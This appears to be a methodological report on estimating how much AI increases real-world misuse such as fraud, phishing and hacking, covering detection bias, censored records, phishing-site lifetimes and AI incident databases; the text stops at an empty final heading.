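# Measuring real-world AI misuse uplift when incidents are short-lived and censored

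## What uplift means and which parts of it can be observed

AI misuse uplift is the extra harm that malicious people achieve because they have AI. The idea applies to fraud, hacking, propaganda, surveillance and weapons development, and it always implies a comparison between the world as it is and the same world without AI. AI developers have based safety commitments on this idea. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI promises to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic and Google have made comparable promises about weapons and cyberattacks.

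Uplift is hard to measure outside the laboratory. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, and the harm people attempt with it is only partly visible because they hide it, many of their efforts end before anyone notices, and the efforts that are discovered are not representative of the rest.

Uplift is the difference between the harmful activity people carry out with AI and what the same people would have done without it. The unit of activity is the campaign, one connected effort by one actor towards a harmful goal, which may involve many accounts, messages or victims. For example, a gang that sends 50,000 fraudulent emails from 200 accounts to empty bank accounts is running one campaign. To compare periods or places, an analyst divides the number of campaigns by the exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of users, targets or miles driven.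 If 300 cryptocurrency exchanges suffer 30 thefts a year, the rate is one theft per ten exchanges, and the same number of thefts among 600 exchanges would be half that rate.

The uplift ratio, U, puts two such rates over each other:

U = (true rate of harmful campaigns with AI available) / (rate there would have been without AI)

Suppose there are 120 campaigns a year per million internet users, and there would have been 100 without AI. Then U is 1.2, and AI accounts for 20 of the 120 campaigns. A U of 1 means the rate would be the same without AI. U can also be below 1, because defenders use AI too, and without it they would lose their AI-run filters and alarms just as attackers would lose their tools. The amount attackers gain from AI while defences stay as they are is a different number, and usually a higher one.

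### One task, one campaign, a whole population

Much confusion arises because "uplift" is used for effects of three different sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues study the smallest, the effect on a person doing a task. They divide the performance of people who have AI by that of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. This ratio is also written U, which can mislead because it compares task scores, not rates of campaigns. In the studies they reviewed, it ranged from 0.94, for teams planning a biological attack, to 2.5, for people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons with Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. If a person could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability.

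Uplift to a whole campaign, which is made up of many tasks, is usually judged by how much faster the campaign ran, how many victims it reached and how far it got into their systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases in which people abused the company's Claude models, calls these measures speed, scale and depth, and defines uplift as how much more harm AI caused than there would have been without it. In one case, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money for not publishing it, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic believes that a year earlier, campaigns like those it describes would have needed many skilled operators. This is an informed judgement, but there is no direct comparison to test it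 against, since no matched group of hackers attempted the same theft without AI.

The ratio defined above, U, covers the whole population of actors and targets, and no simple rule derives it from results at the lower levels. Suppose AI doubles the speed at which fraudsters write their messages, so the task-level ratio is 2. If writing used to take 10 of the 100 hours in a campaign, a campaign now takes 95. If 100 fraudsters who each ran one campaign put the saved time into more fraud, they now run about 105, and U is 1.05. If the supply of bank accounts for moving the money still limits them to 100 campaigns, U is 1. If they run 105 and AI also lets 60 people who couldn't run a campaign before run one each, the total is 165 and U is 1.65. All three outcomes are compatible with the same laboratory result. U also doesn't measure the size of campaigns. If AI doubled the amount stolen in each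 theft without increasing the number of campaigns, U would stay at 1 while losses doubled, so measuring harm requires a second ratio that compares losses instead of campaigns.

The levels differ in what an observer can see. For a single task, an experimenter can observe both sides of the comparison by giving AI to only some of the volunteers. For a campaign, investigators may see much of what the actor did with AI, but they have to imagine the rest, including what the actor would have done without it. For the population, they see only part of the numerator and none of the denominator.

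### Why the use of AI does not establish uplift

In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft on record. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation. AI played a part in the attack, so the case is a good test of how much we can infer about uplift from knowing that AI was involved.

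*Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (The Korea Times, 2026) is a Reuters account of the exchange's own findings. In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and move cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the device and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers could see who worked on the team. In September, a second, job-hunting engineer downloaded malicious code after an interview that included a video meeting with the head of a company that did not exist. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later they started the theft and moved 233 million units of the currency XRP in the first four minutes.

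On 30 October, four days before Binance published its account of the hack, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a warning that the hack signalled a wave of AI attacks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) also quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that AI is "making hacking so much easier now". Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, disagreed. In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), he argued that the new element was the victim's AI rather than the attacker's. He said "None of it required a model" about the remaining steps, which were a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission.

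Segal's reading fits the published timeline better than Zhao's because security experts had warned about North Korea's fake job interviews for years. But uplift is the difference AI makes, so AI can provide uplift even on a step that doesn't require it. The attackers could have invented their fictitious company by hand, but using a model could still have saved them weeks. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts think the hackers may be using AI to research targets and trick employees, though nobody has confirmed it.

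AI was certainly involved in only one step, when the attackers used the hijacked tool to reach the two developers' machines. The tool added nothing to the harm if they would have reached those machines that week by some other route, and it accounts for the whole loss if they would have failed without it. Most likely, their success without the tool was neither certain nor impossible. If, purely for illustration, they had a 60% chance of success without the tool and 90% with it, the tool added 30 percentage points, and its expected contribution was 0.3 × $6.3 billion, or about $1.9 billion. No investigator has published the evidence needed to determine the actual percentages. A headline that attributes the full $6.3 billion to AI in effect assumes that the attackers had no chance of success without the tool.

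The case also shows how much U depends on which AI the comparison removes. Removing all AI would also remove Binance's internal tool, so whatever the tool contributed would count towards U. The tool would remain if the comparison removed only the attackers' access to commercial models, which is the comparison an AI developer would care about.

### From event to statistic

Cases drop out at each stage between a campaign and its appearance in the data. The campaign has to leave a trace, someone has to detect the trace, and someone has to recognise that AI was involved. Someone then has to report the campaign, and a person or a program has to count it.

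Traces of misuse can be faint or point to the wrong person. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a model. The hacktivist's program switched between keys, so its traffic blended in with that of the keys' legitimate owners. An analyst who treated each key as a separate user could have mistaken the campaign for several shorter ones, or noticed nothing unusual. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer has no traffic to inspect.

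It is hard to tell reliably whether an attacker used AI. In April 2026, thieves stole almost $600 million in two attacks on cryptocurrency platforms. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, told the Miami Herald that AI had very probably helped, because the heists showed such a leap in sophistication. He may well be right, but a record built on such inferences cannot show that AI makes attacks more sophisticated, because the cases were included for being sophisticated. It would also leave out simple attacks in which AI did the tedious work.

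Reporting depends on people who may have reasons to keep quiet. Segal observes that an employee who ran a fake recruiter's code can raise the alarm only by admitting to having interviewed for another job on a company laptop. Organisations also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

Finally, the count depends on how an incident is defined. An incident is an event recorded, for example in a database or a breach report, as a case of harm or attempted harm. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, groups the breaches of three platforms under one heading and bases the label on a press article's explicit mention of the use of AI. In the entry, AI "directly caused" the harm, and the investigators' qualifier "highly likely"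 is missing. So the later stages can add doubtful cases as well as lose real ones. The unit of counting can also vary. The Binance theft was one campaign, but a database could record it as one theft or as a series of breaches from June to October, and a database of attempts might add the 57 suspected North Korean threats that Binance says it stopped in 2026.

Some campaigns are lost at each stage between the incident and the statistics, and these losses multiply. Suppose AI played a part in 1,000 campaigns. If 900 leave a usable trace, defenders detect half of those, investigators recognise the AI in 40% of the detected cases, victims or companies report half of the recognised cases, and a database picks up 80% of the reports, then 72 campaigns reach the statistics. A campaign's detection probability, p, is the chance that it enters a given record, which here is 0.072. If investigators recognised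 the AI in 60% of detected cases instead, the count would rise to 108 with the same number of campaigns.

### Cut short, or missing altogether

All such records have two kinds of gap, which statisticians name separately because the remedies differ. Right censoring means that a case is known but its end or full extent is not. For example, Anthropic banned the accounts of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that had targeted roughly fifty organisations. The company cannot know how many more the group would have targeted, or did target with another developer's model, so fifty is a minimum. Left truncation means that cases that ended before they could be observed are missing, and nobody knows how many there were. A fraudster who opens an account, cheats three people in two days and abandons it before any reviewer looks leaves no entry in the developer's abuse records.

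A censored case still carries information, because the analyst can include it in the total and record its duration as "at least three weeks", for example. Medical researchers have long used this method for patients who leave a trial early. It normally assumes that the cut-off is unrelated to how the case would have continued. That assumption is weak when the cut-off is a ban, because a developer presumably bans the most aggressive users soonest.

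A truncated incident is missing from the data entirely. Suppose a developer knows of ten campaigns, four of which lasted longer than a month. If those ten are all there were, 40% of campaigns are long-lived. If another ninety came and went within days, the true share is 4%. The ten known cases would look the same either way, so deciding between the two figures requires outside information about how the other cases went unseen. Truncation also interferes with comparisons over time. If AI lets criminals finish in a day what used to take a month, more of their campaigns will end before anyone looks, and the number of recorded campaigns may fall even as the harm grows.

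### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Evidence about misuse comes from laboratories as well as from records of this kind. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts this evidence by the question it can answer. Plausibility is whether a given system can serve a given malicious use at all, which testers usually check by playing the attacker. Performance is how well the system serves that use, including whether it beats the alternatives. Observed use covers whether people use the system this way in practice, which application they choose, who they are and how often they do it.

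The distinction helps avoid the common mistake of treating plausible misuse as proof of uplift. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result drew attention from policymakers, but it showed only that such misuse was plausible, because nobody had checked whether a search engine would have served the students as well. Laboratory evidence, in turn, cannot show what people will choose to do. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American analysts feared that publishing the source code of encryption software would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

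Observed use is thus the only stage with direct evidence about real behaviour. It is not enough to determine U, because even a complete list of everyone who misused a model would not show what they would have done without it. The list is also never complete. Goldstein and Sastry warn of a selection effect, in which conclusions drawn from detected malicious uses are biased if the many undetected ones differ systematically from them. Citing work on cyberattack databases, they add that when secret cases differ from public ones, collecting more data only appears to solve the problem. For example, if newspapers cover only thefts above $10 million, collecting ten times as many reports will give a more precise picture of large thefts but no information about smaller ones.

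## How short campaigns and uneven detection distort the record

The probability p of detecting a campaign depends partly on how long the campaign lasts, so AI can distort the record just by making campaigns faster. A small model shows how large the distortion can be.

### Duration and the chance of detection

Suppose that a campaign lasts D days and that people notice it at a constant rate of h per day while it is live. If h is 0.1, the chance that someone notices it in any given hour is 0.1/24, or about 0.4%. The campaign stays hidden only if it gets through every hour. For one day, the chance of that is (1 − 0.1/24) multiplied by itself 24 times, which is about 0.905. Dividing the day into ever shorter slices brings the figure to exp(−0.1), where exp is the exponential function, and for D days it is exp(−hD). The chance of detection is the rest:

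p = 1 − exp(−hD)

At a detection rate of h = 0.1 per day, the probability p that a campaign enters the record is 0.63 if it lasts ten days and 0.095 if it lasts one day. The ten-day campaign is less than ten times as likely to be recorded because each campaign enters the record only once, however many people notice it.

An invented example shows how this can distort a trend. Before AI, criminals run 100 ten-day campaigns a year, and investigators record about 63 of them. AI then lets the criminals finish each campaign in a day, and they run 300 a year. The investigators work as before but record only about 29. The number of recorded campaigns falls by about 55% even though the actual number has tripled.

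The opposite error, mistaking better detection for more misuse, is just as easy to make. Suppose that criminals run 100 ten-day campaigns a year and AI makes no difference to these campaigns, but worries about AI lead companies to hire more reviewers, which doubles the daily detection rate h from 0.1 to 0.2. The probability p of detecting a campaign then rises to 0.86, and the count goes from 63 to 86, an apparent increase of 37%.

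The size of the distortion in the first example depends on h. When h is very low, p is close to h × D, so the expected count is roughly h times the total number of days campaigns were live. That total fell from 1,000 to 300 even though the number of campaigns tripled. When h is high, investigators catch nearly every campaign, so the count is close to the true number. The ratios below use unrounded counts.

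| Rate of notice per day (h) | Recorded out of 100 ten-day campaigns | Recorded out of 300 one-day campaigns | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 29 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 118 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 100 | 259 | 2.59 |

In this example, the record shows an increase only if h is above about 0.4 per day.

The model also keeps h the same when campaigns speed up. That is reasonable if reviewers detect campaigns by checking a sample of accounts each day, but less reasonable if detection depends on victims' complaints. A one-day campaign that reaches as many victims as a ten-day campaign used to reach may produce ten times as many complaints per day. Then h is 1 instead of 0.1, p stays at 0.63, and the full threefold rise appears in the record. The distortion should therefore be worst for crimes whose victims never find out or never complain.

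### Discovery after the event

People can also discover a campaign after it has ended, from server logs, bank records or saved messages. Suppose that an organisation keeps its logs for L days and that investigators discover old campaigns in them at a rate of g per day. The formula becomes

p = 1 − exp(−hD − gL)

With g = 0.01 and logs that last 90 days, p is 0.85 for the ten-day campaigns and 0.63 for the one-day campaigns. The counts in the invented example become 85 and 190, so the recorded increase is 2.2-fold, much closer to the true threefold rise. If the organisation deletes its logs after 30 days, the counts are 73 and 99. The shorter retention period would thus remove almost half of the one-day campaigns from the record without any change in crime. If the organisation keeps no logs, L is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

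Late discovery matters a great deal for internet domains, the registered names of websites, such as example.com. Researchers often rely on registries' daily lists of existing domains, so they miss any domain registered and deleted between two lists. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap using the Dutch registry's complete records. Over three months, 714 Dutch domains disappeared within 24 hours of registration, and 334 of them never appeared in a daily list. The researchers recovered 99 of the 334 from public logs of websites' security certificates, which outlast the domains.

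They also confirmed 42,358 such short-lived domains under international endings such as .com. Two large registrars told them in private that most domains of this kind are malicious. Ten blocklists, the lists of dangerous addresses used by browsers and filters, flagged only 2,123 of the domains, and 2,006 of those were flagged after they were gone. Only 117, or about three in every thousand, were flagged earlier. The researchers kept checking the blocklists for another three months after the first three ended, and would have counted fewer flagged domains if they hadn't. The same delay can make the latest months in any record look quieter than they were.

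Traces of text-message phishing expire too. Phishing uses fake messages and websites to trick people into giving up passwords or money. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that nearly all of 50 websites taken from existing collections of such messages had become harmless by the time they were checked. Someone who investigates an old report by visiting the address could easily conclude that no attack happened.

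### One observed ratio, two unknowns

Let N₀ be the true number of campaigns in a period before AI and N₁ the number in a period with AI, with detection probabilities p₀ and p₁. The expected counts are N₀ × p₀ and N₁ × p₁. If exposure is the same in both periods, dividing the second count by the first gives (N₁/N₀) × (p₁/p₀). If the earlier period also shows what the later one would have been like without AI, which is a strong assumption, N₁/N₀ is the uplift ratio, and

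observed ratio = U × (p₁/p₀)

In the first invented example, U is 3 and p falls from 0.63 to 0.095, so the observed ratio is 0.45. In the second, U is 1 and p rises from 0.63 to 0.86, so the observed ratio is 1.37.

Counts provide only the left-hand side of this equation. An observed ratio of 1.37 fits a U of 1 if p rose by 37%, and a U of 3 if p fell by 54%. It also fits a U of 0.7, which would mean that AI reduced the number of campaigns, if p almost doubled. Separating U from the change in p requires another source of information about p, such as the overlap between independent lists, which is used to estimate the number of missing cases.

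In the first example, p fell by 85% because the campaigns became shorter, even though the investigators did the same work in both years. Analysts sometimes treat p as constant because they know of no change in detection, but that is not enough reason to do so.

### Why long campaigns dominate

The same mechanism also skews the mix of cases within a single period toward long campaigns, an effect called length-biased sampling. Suppose criminals run 100 one-day campaigns and 100 twenty-day campaigns. At h = 0.1, investigators record about 10 of the short ones and 86 of the long ones, so long campaigns make up 90% of the record but only half of the true total. The recorded campaigns would have lasted 18.1 days on average, compared with 10.5 days for all campaigns.

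This distortion can also hide the use of AI. If half of all campaigns use AI and last one day, while the other half don't use it and last ten, only 13% of the campaigns in the record will have used AI. An analyst might conclude that AI is still rare in crime when half of all campaigns already use it.

Phishing data show the pattern that length bias would produce. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, followed 286,237 phishing addresses and checked every half hour whether each was still online. Only 18.4% appeared in Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox. The listed sites stayed online for a median of 7.86 hours and the unlisted ones for 2.67 hours. Someone who studied only Google's list would overestimate the typical lifetime of a phishing site by a wide margin.

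Length bias is probably not the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues think Google prioritizes high-impact sites, which may last longer for other reasons. Also, 84% of the listings came after the site had gone, so for those sites extra time online could have made a listing more likely only indirectly, for instance by giving more people a chance to report the site.

### Bans and survivors

Bans make recorded durations too short, because they end campaigns when they are discovered. Suppose that, in the even mix of one-day and twenty-day campaigns, a developer bans each actor as soon as anyone notices the campaign. The recorded campaigns that would have lasted twenty days now last 6.9 days on average, and the average for all recorded campaigns is 6.2 days, well below the true 10.5. Without bans, length bias had pushed the recorded average above 10.5 days.

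Faster bans shorten the recorded durations further. If h doubles to 0.2, the twenty-day campaigns have an average recorded duration of only 4.6 days. An analyst who saw durations drop by a third might mistakenly conclude that AI had made criminals faster, when the drop came from faster review.

The final harm is also uncertain, because stolen passwords still work after the site that collected them has gone. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a major financial company to trace what happened to customers who had visited phishing sites. Fraudulent transactions followed an average of 5.2 days after the visit, and about 4% came more than two weeks later. A record that ends when the site is removed would miss most of these transactions.

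Survivorship bias makes it hard to judge from recorded cases how capable the actors are. In the model, the probability of detection (p) depends on the daily detection hazard (h) and the campaign's length in days (D) only through their product. A careless fraudster with an h of 0.5 who works for four days therefore has the same p, 0.86, as a careful one with an h of 0.02 who works for 100 days. If most recorded actors are careless, people who misuse AI will look clumsier than they are, and if most are persistent, they will look more formidable. A careful fraudster who finishes in four days has a p of only 0.08 and will usually be missing from the record in either case. We can't tell from records alone which type dominates, so the direction of the bias remains open for each record.

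Lee and colleagues found that sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for sites that changed once. They take this as evidence that visual changes help sites evade detection. But their program checked each site only every half hour, so it could not have recorded 100 changes on a site that lasted less than about fifty hours. The changes may have helped these sites last longer, or the sites may simply have had more time to change.

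### How long phishing operations last

Developers' reports give durations for only some AI-assisted campaigns, but researchers have measured how long phishing sites last for almost two decades. Their figures range from about an hour to most of a year, mainly because they use different events to mark the start and end of a site's life.

Early measurements come from the University of Cambridge, where Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, tested reported sites twice an hour. They found that an ordinary site stayed online for a mean of 62 hours and a median of 20. The mean was about three times the median because a few sites lasted for weeks, one of them for more than seventeen weeks. The figures omit the time before the first report, which makes lifetimes look too short. They also omit sites that were already offline when the researchers first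 checked, because a dead link might have been a mistyped address. This second omission, called left truncation, makes lifetimes look too long.

People in the industry thought the figures were somewhat high, and a later comparison explained why. Banks pay take-down companies to get fake sites removed, and these companies did not share their lists of sites with competitors. *How hard can it be to measure phishing?* (Moore and Clayton, 2010) reports that sites lasted a mean of 13 hours if the company responsible for removing them knew about them, and 112 hours if only a competitor did. The companies had judged removal speed only from the sites they knew about. The result also shows a limit of the simple model, which treats D as fixed in advance. Detection shortens D, so the sites that last longest include many that the company responsible for removing them never knew about.

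Oest and colleagues came closer to timing whole attacks. Many phishing pages load logos or other files from the genuine company's servers, or send victims there afterwards, so the company can see when people visit the fake page. Over one year, an average of 21 hours passed between the first and last victim's visit. Even the attacks that reached blocklists were detected almost nine hours after the first visit, when about 63% of the victims had already been there. The study covers a single brand, and its method picked up only 39% of the known phishing hosts that imitated that brand. It also used traffic only from one week before to one week after each report, which limits the influence of very long attacks on the average.

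Detection delays are much longer when measured from a domain's registration. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) covers 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months. The median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days for domains that attackers had registered themselves and 86 days for compromised domains, where attackers had broken into a legitimate owner's website.

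Both numbers measure a domain's age at detection, not how long an attack went unnoticed. An attacker can register a domain and leave it idle for weeks before using it. A compromised site existed before anyone abused it, so the 86 days for that group include a period of innocent use. The division between the groups is also uncertain. Lim and colleagues used four tests of a domain's name and registration to identify domains that attackers had created, and treated the rest as compromised. Half of the supposedly compromised domains were less than three months old at detection, which is young for established websites, so some were probably attackers' own domains with unremarkable names.

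*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security scanners. For the domains that attackers had created, the median time from registration to first detection was 60 days, although 30% were detected within a week. This figure is almost four times the earlier study's, but the two are not directly comparable. The new study covers all kinds of malicious domains instead of phishing alone, counts a domain only if at least five scanners flagged it, and treats any domain up to three years old as created by the attacker unless it is very popular.

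The time from detection to removal is no more consistent. Lim and colleagues found that domains disappeared from the registries' lists an average of 11.5 days after detection. *INFERMAL* (2025) gives an average of 61 to 70 minutes between a phishing domain's appearance on a blocklist and its removal from the domain name system. A researcher who uses either number as D in the model without checking what it measures could be wrong by a factor of more than 200.

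Detection is also uneven across targets. In Lim and colleagues' data, the median delay was 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service and 440 days for those imitating Microsoft. If criminals switched from imitating one to imitating the other, the number of domains listed at the end of the year would change even if the true number did not. *PhiShark2026* (2026), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, similarly cautions that the public lists it draws on reflect what their contributors can see and choose to report.

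### Choosing what to count

Durations and counts both depend on what counts as one case. When Oest and colleagues grouped addresses that shared a domain into campaigns, the average length rose from 21 hours to 13.55 days. *Tracking What Works* (2026) measured whole campaigns of infostealers, which are programs that copy passwords from a victim's computer, and found a median lifespan of 22 days. Individual phishing addresses in the study by Lee and colleagues survived for a median of 5.46 hours after being listed. At h = 0.1, p would be 0.02 for a lifespan of 5.46 hours and 0.89 for one of 22 days. The crimes are different, but the contrast shows that using the lifetime of a single address for a whole campaign can make the campaign seem almost impossible to detect.

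Clayton and Moore argue that the usual units of measurement often reflect defences more than crime. Phishing gangs make every web address (URL) unique because spam filters look for repeated ones, so a URL count mostly reflects the gangs' effort to evade the filters. For much the same reason, they buy new domains before the old ones stop working. They also switch between large numbers of hijacked machines, and counting these hosts gives only a rough minimum for the size of the network.

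Moore and Clayton compared 2007 figures for two phishing systems that they believed belonged to the same gang. The older system generated 18,680 reports, covering 421 domains on 125 machines. The newer one generated 1,803 reports, covering 72 domains on 4,287 machines. The older system was about ten times as large by number of reports, but the newer one was about 34 times as large by number of machines, and a count of gangs would have recorded the two as a single case.

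The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, now counts unique phishing sites instead of URLs. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) explains that criminals may advertise one site through thousands of customised URLs. Counting sites removes that duplication, but a gang that spreads one fraud over fifty domains will presumably still be counted many times.

The choice of unit can reverse a trend. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) analysed phishing emails that reached employees at thousands of organisations. Between January 2020 and January 2021, the number of emails rose by 30% and the number of campaigns by 10%, but the number of internet addresses that sent them fell by 20%. Adjusting for exposure also changes the result, because the sample of legitimate email shrank from about 2 billion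 messages to 1.3 billion, so the number of phishing emails per legitimate email roughly doubled.

The campaign is the best of these units for measuring uplift because it comes closest to one decision by one actor to do harm, but it is also the hardest to observe. Luo and colleagues treated emails as one campaign if they had the same sender address and essentially the same subject line. That rule works as long as criminals reuse their text. If a fraudster had a language model write a new subject line for every recipient, the rule would split one campaign into thousands, and the record would show an enormous increase in crime when only the wording had changed.

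## What AI incident databases capture and miss

Public databases of AI incidents are the obvious source for a count of misuse. Two of the best known draw on news coverage, and a third relabels the cases in one of those two, so all three depend on what journalists notice.

### How a case gets in

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, most of which are news articles. Editors decide whether each one describes an actual or narrowly avoided harm involving an AI system, and they file all reports of the same event under one incident number. Incidents include invented legal citations and robotaxi crashes as well as fraud. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of them pass on articles they happen to read rather than searching for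 incidents, so the database's contents depend heavily on what a small group reads.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is largely automatic. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant news. The software processes news in a moving four-day window, so a follow-up article a week later can become a new entry. Duplicates also occur within the window. On 4 December 2026 the monitor listed one fall in the price of Bitcoin twice, both times as a hazard because investors feared that AI would break its cryptography. Each entry adds one to the total, but entries differ enormously in scale. One covers AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. Another covers a single romance scam against an 81-year-old man in Taiwan, which bank staff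 and police stopped before he lost anything.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to label incidents from reports in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. It collects no cases of its own. To check the labels, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. Several models agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. That is a low standard, because the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

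AI incident databases rely on news, so they capture some kinds of events more than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect them to include acute, dramatic and novel harms that obviously involve AI and have vocal, English-speaking victims. They think slow or diffuse harms will mostly be absent, and that terrorism cases may be missing because governments keep them quiet.

Whether a database captures a case of misuse probably depends most on how visible the AI is. A deepfake, which is a fake video, image or voice recording made with AI, can often be recognized as one, while readers of a well-written phishing email can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The tracker's figures fit this pattern. Of 426 incidents caused by malicious actors, 329 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and the MIT AI Risk Repository notes that very few are cyberattacks. The small number of cyberattacks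 is weak evidence about how often hackers use AI, since a journalist would rarely be able to tell.

### What a rising total can mean

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to the security blog RockCyber, citing Stanford's AI Index. The pace has picked up since. *AI Incident Roundup*, by one of the database's editors (Atherton, 2025), listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. Atherton (2026) listed 148 for May to July 2026, and the database added about 210 more by mid-November. The OECD's much larger monitor held about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of almost 25 a day.

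Misuse makes up roughly half of the recent cases in the AI Incident Database. The tracker attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025, though the 2025 figure apparently covers only part of the year. In Atherton's grouping of the 148 cases from mid-2026, scams, political manipulation and sexual imagery account for 64 cases, or 43%. The share rises to 59% if two mixed groups are included, one covering cybersecurity and AI agents and the other privacy and synthetic media.

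Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents involving malicious actors have increased eightfold since 2022. Atherton told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise in incidents. If each case were now four times as likely to reach the database, the true increase would be twofold.

Which incidents a database records also depends on where its editors look. In the spring of 2026, fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. Fifteen of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in the political group. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

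The total can also rise because criminals start using AI for crimes they would have committed anyway. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters a year impersonate celebrities, and the share who use AI to do it goes from 5% to 40%. The number of AI incidents rises eightfold, from 50 to 400, but there is no additional fraud, so the uplift ratio, U, is 1.

Cases in the AI Incident Database vary as much in size as those in the OECD's database. One entry covers a Canadian woman who lost $14,000 to a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast, and another covers a Taiwanese ring that, according to prosecutors, used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

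### A test against mandatory reports

To find out how well news coverage tracks harm, researchers need a better record to compare it with. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses California's collision reports for self-driving cars. The state requires every company that tests these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. The paper compares the monthly number of these collisions with the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. It gives the overlap as 85 months, but those dates span only 74, so one of the figures must be wrong. The results below are too weak for the difference to matter much.

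The database had at most four incidents in any month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series were weakly correlated (r = 0.123), so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late reporting does not explain the mismatch. Shifting the database series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

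Abraham and colleagues then sorted the months into phases, as health agencies do with epidemics. There are six: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. They applied the same rules to both series, using each month's level relative to the average and its recent trend. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

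kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Some disagreement was inevitable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had collisions in every month. But even in the other 39 months, the phases matched only 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

The researchers also used an algorithm to find when the average level of each series shifted. It found five shifts in the California data and three in the media data, but only those of February 2021 and November 2024 appeared in both. Abraham and colleagues think the shifts found only in the California data, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

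Incident counts based on news coverage can rise while reported collisions fall, and Cruise is the clearest example. The company stopped operating in October 2023, after one of its self-driving cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the same period, self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly because the press was writing about Cruise.

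Some of the mismatch is unrelated to journalists' choices. The media series extends beyond California and includes Tesla cases in which a human driver was supervising. Small numbers also weaken any correlation. Suppose California averaged ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and reporters covered a random 7% of them. The correlation between their monthly counts and the full record would be only about 0.4. The measured value is well below that, so the database probably tracked the full record less well than a random sample would have. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from journalists' choices and how much from the difference in scope.

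### From vehicles to misuse

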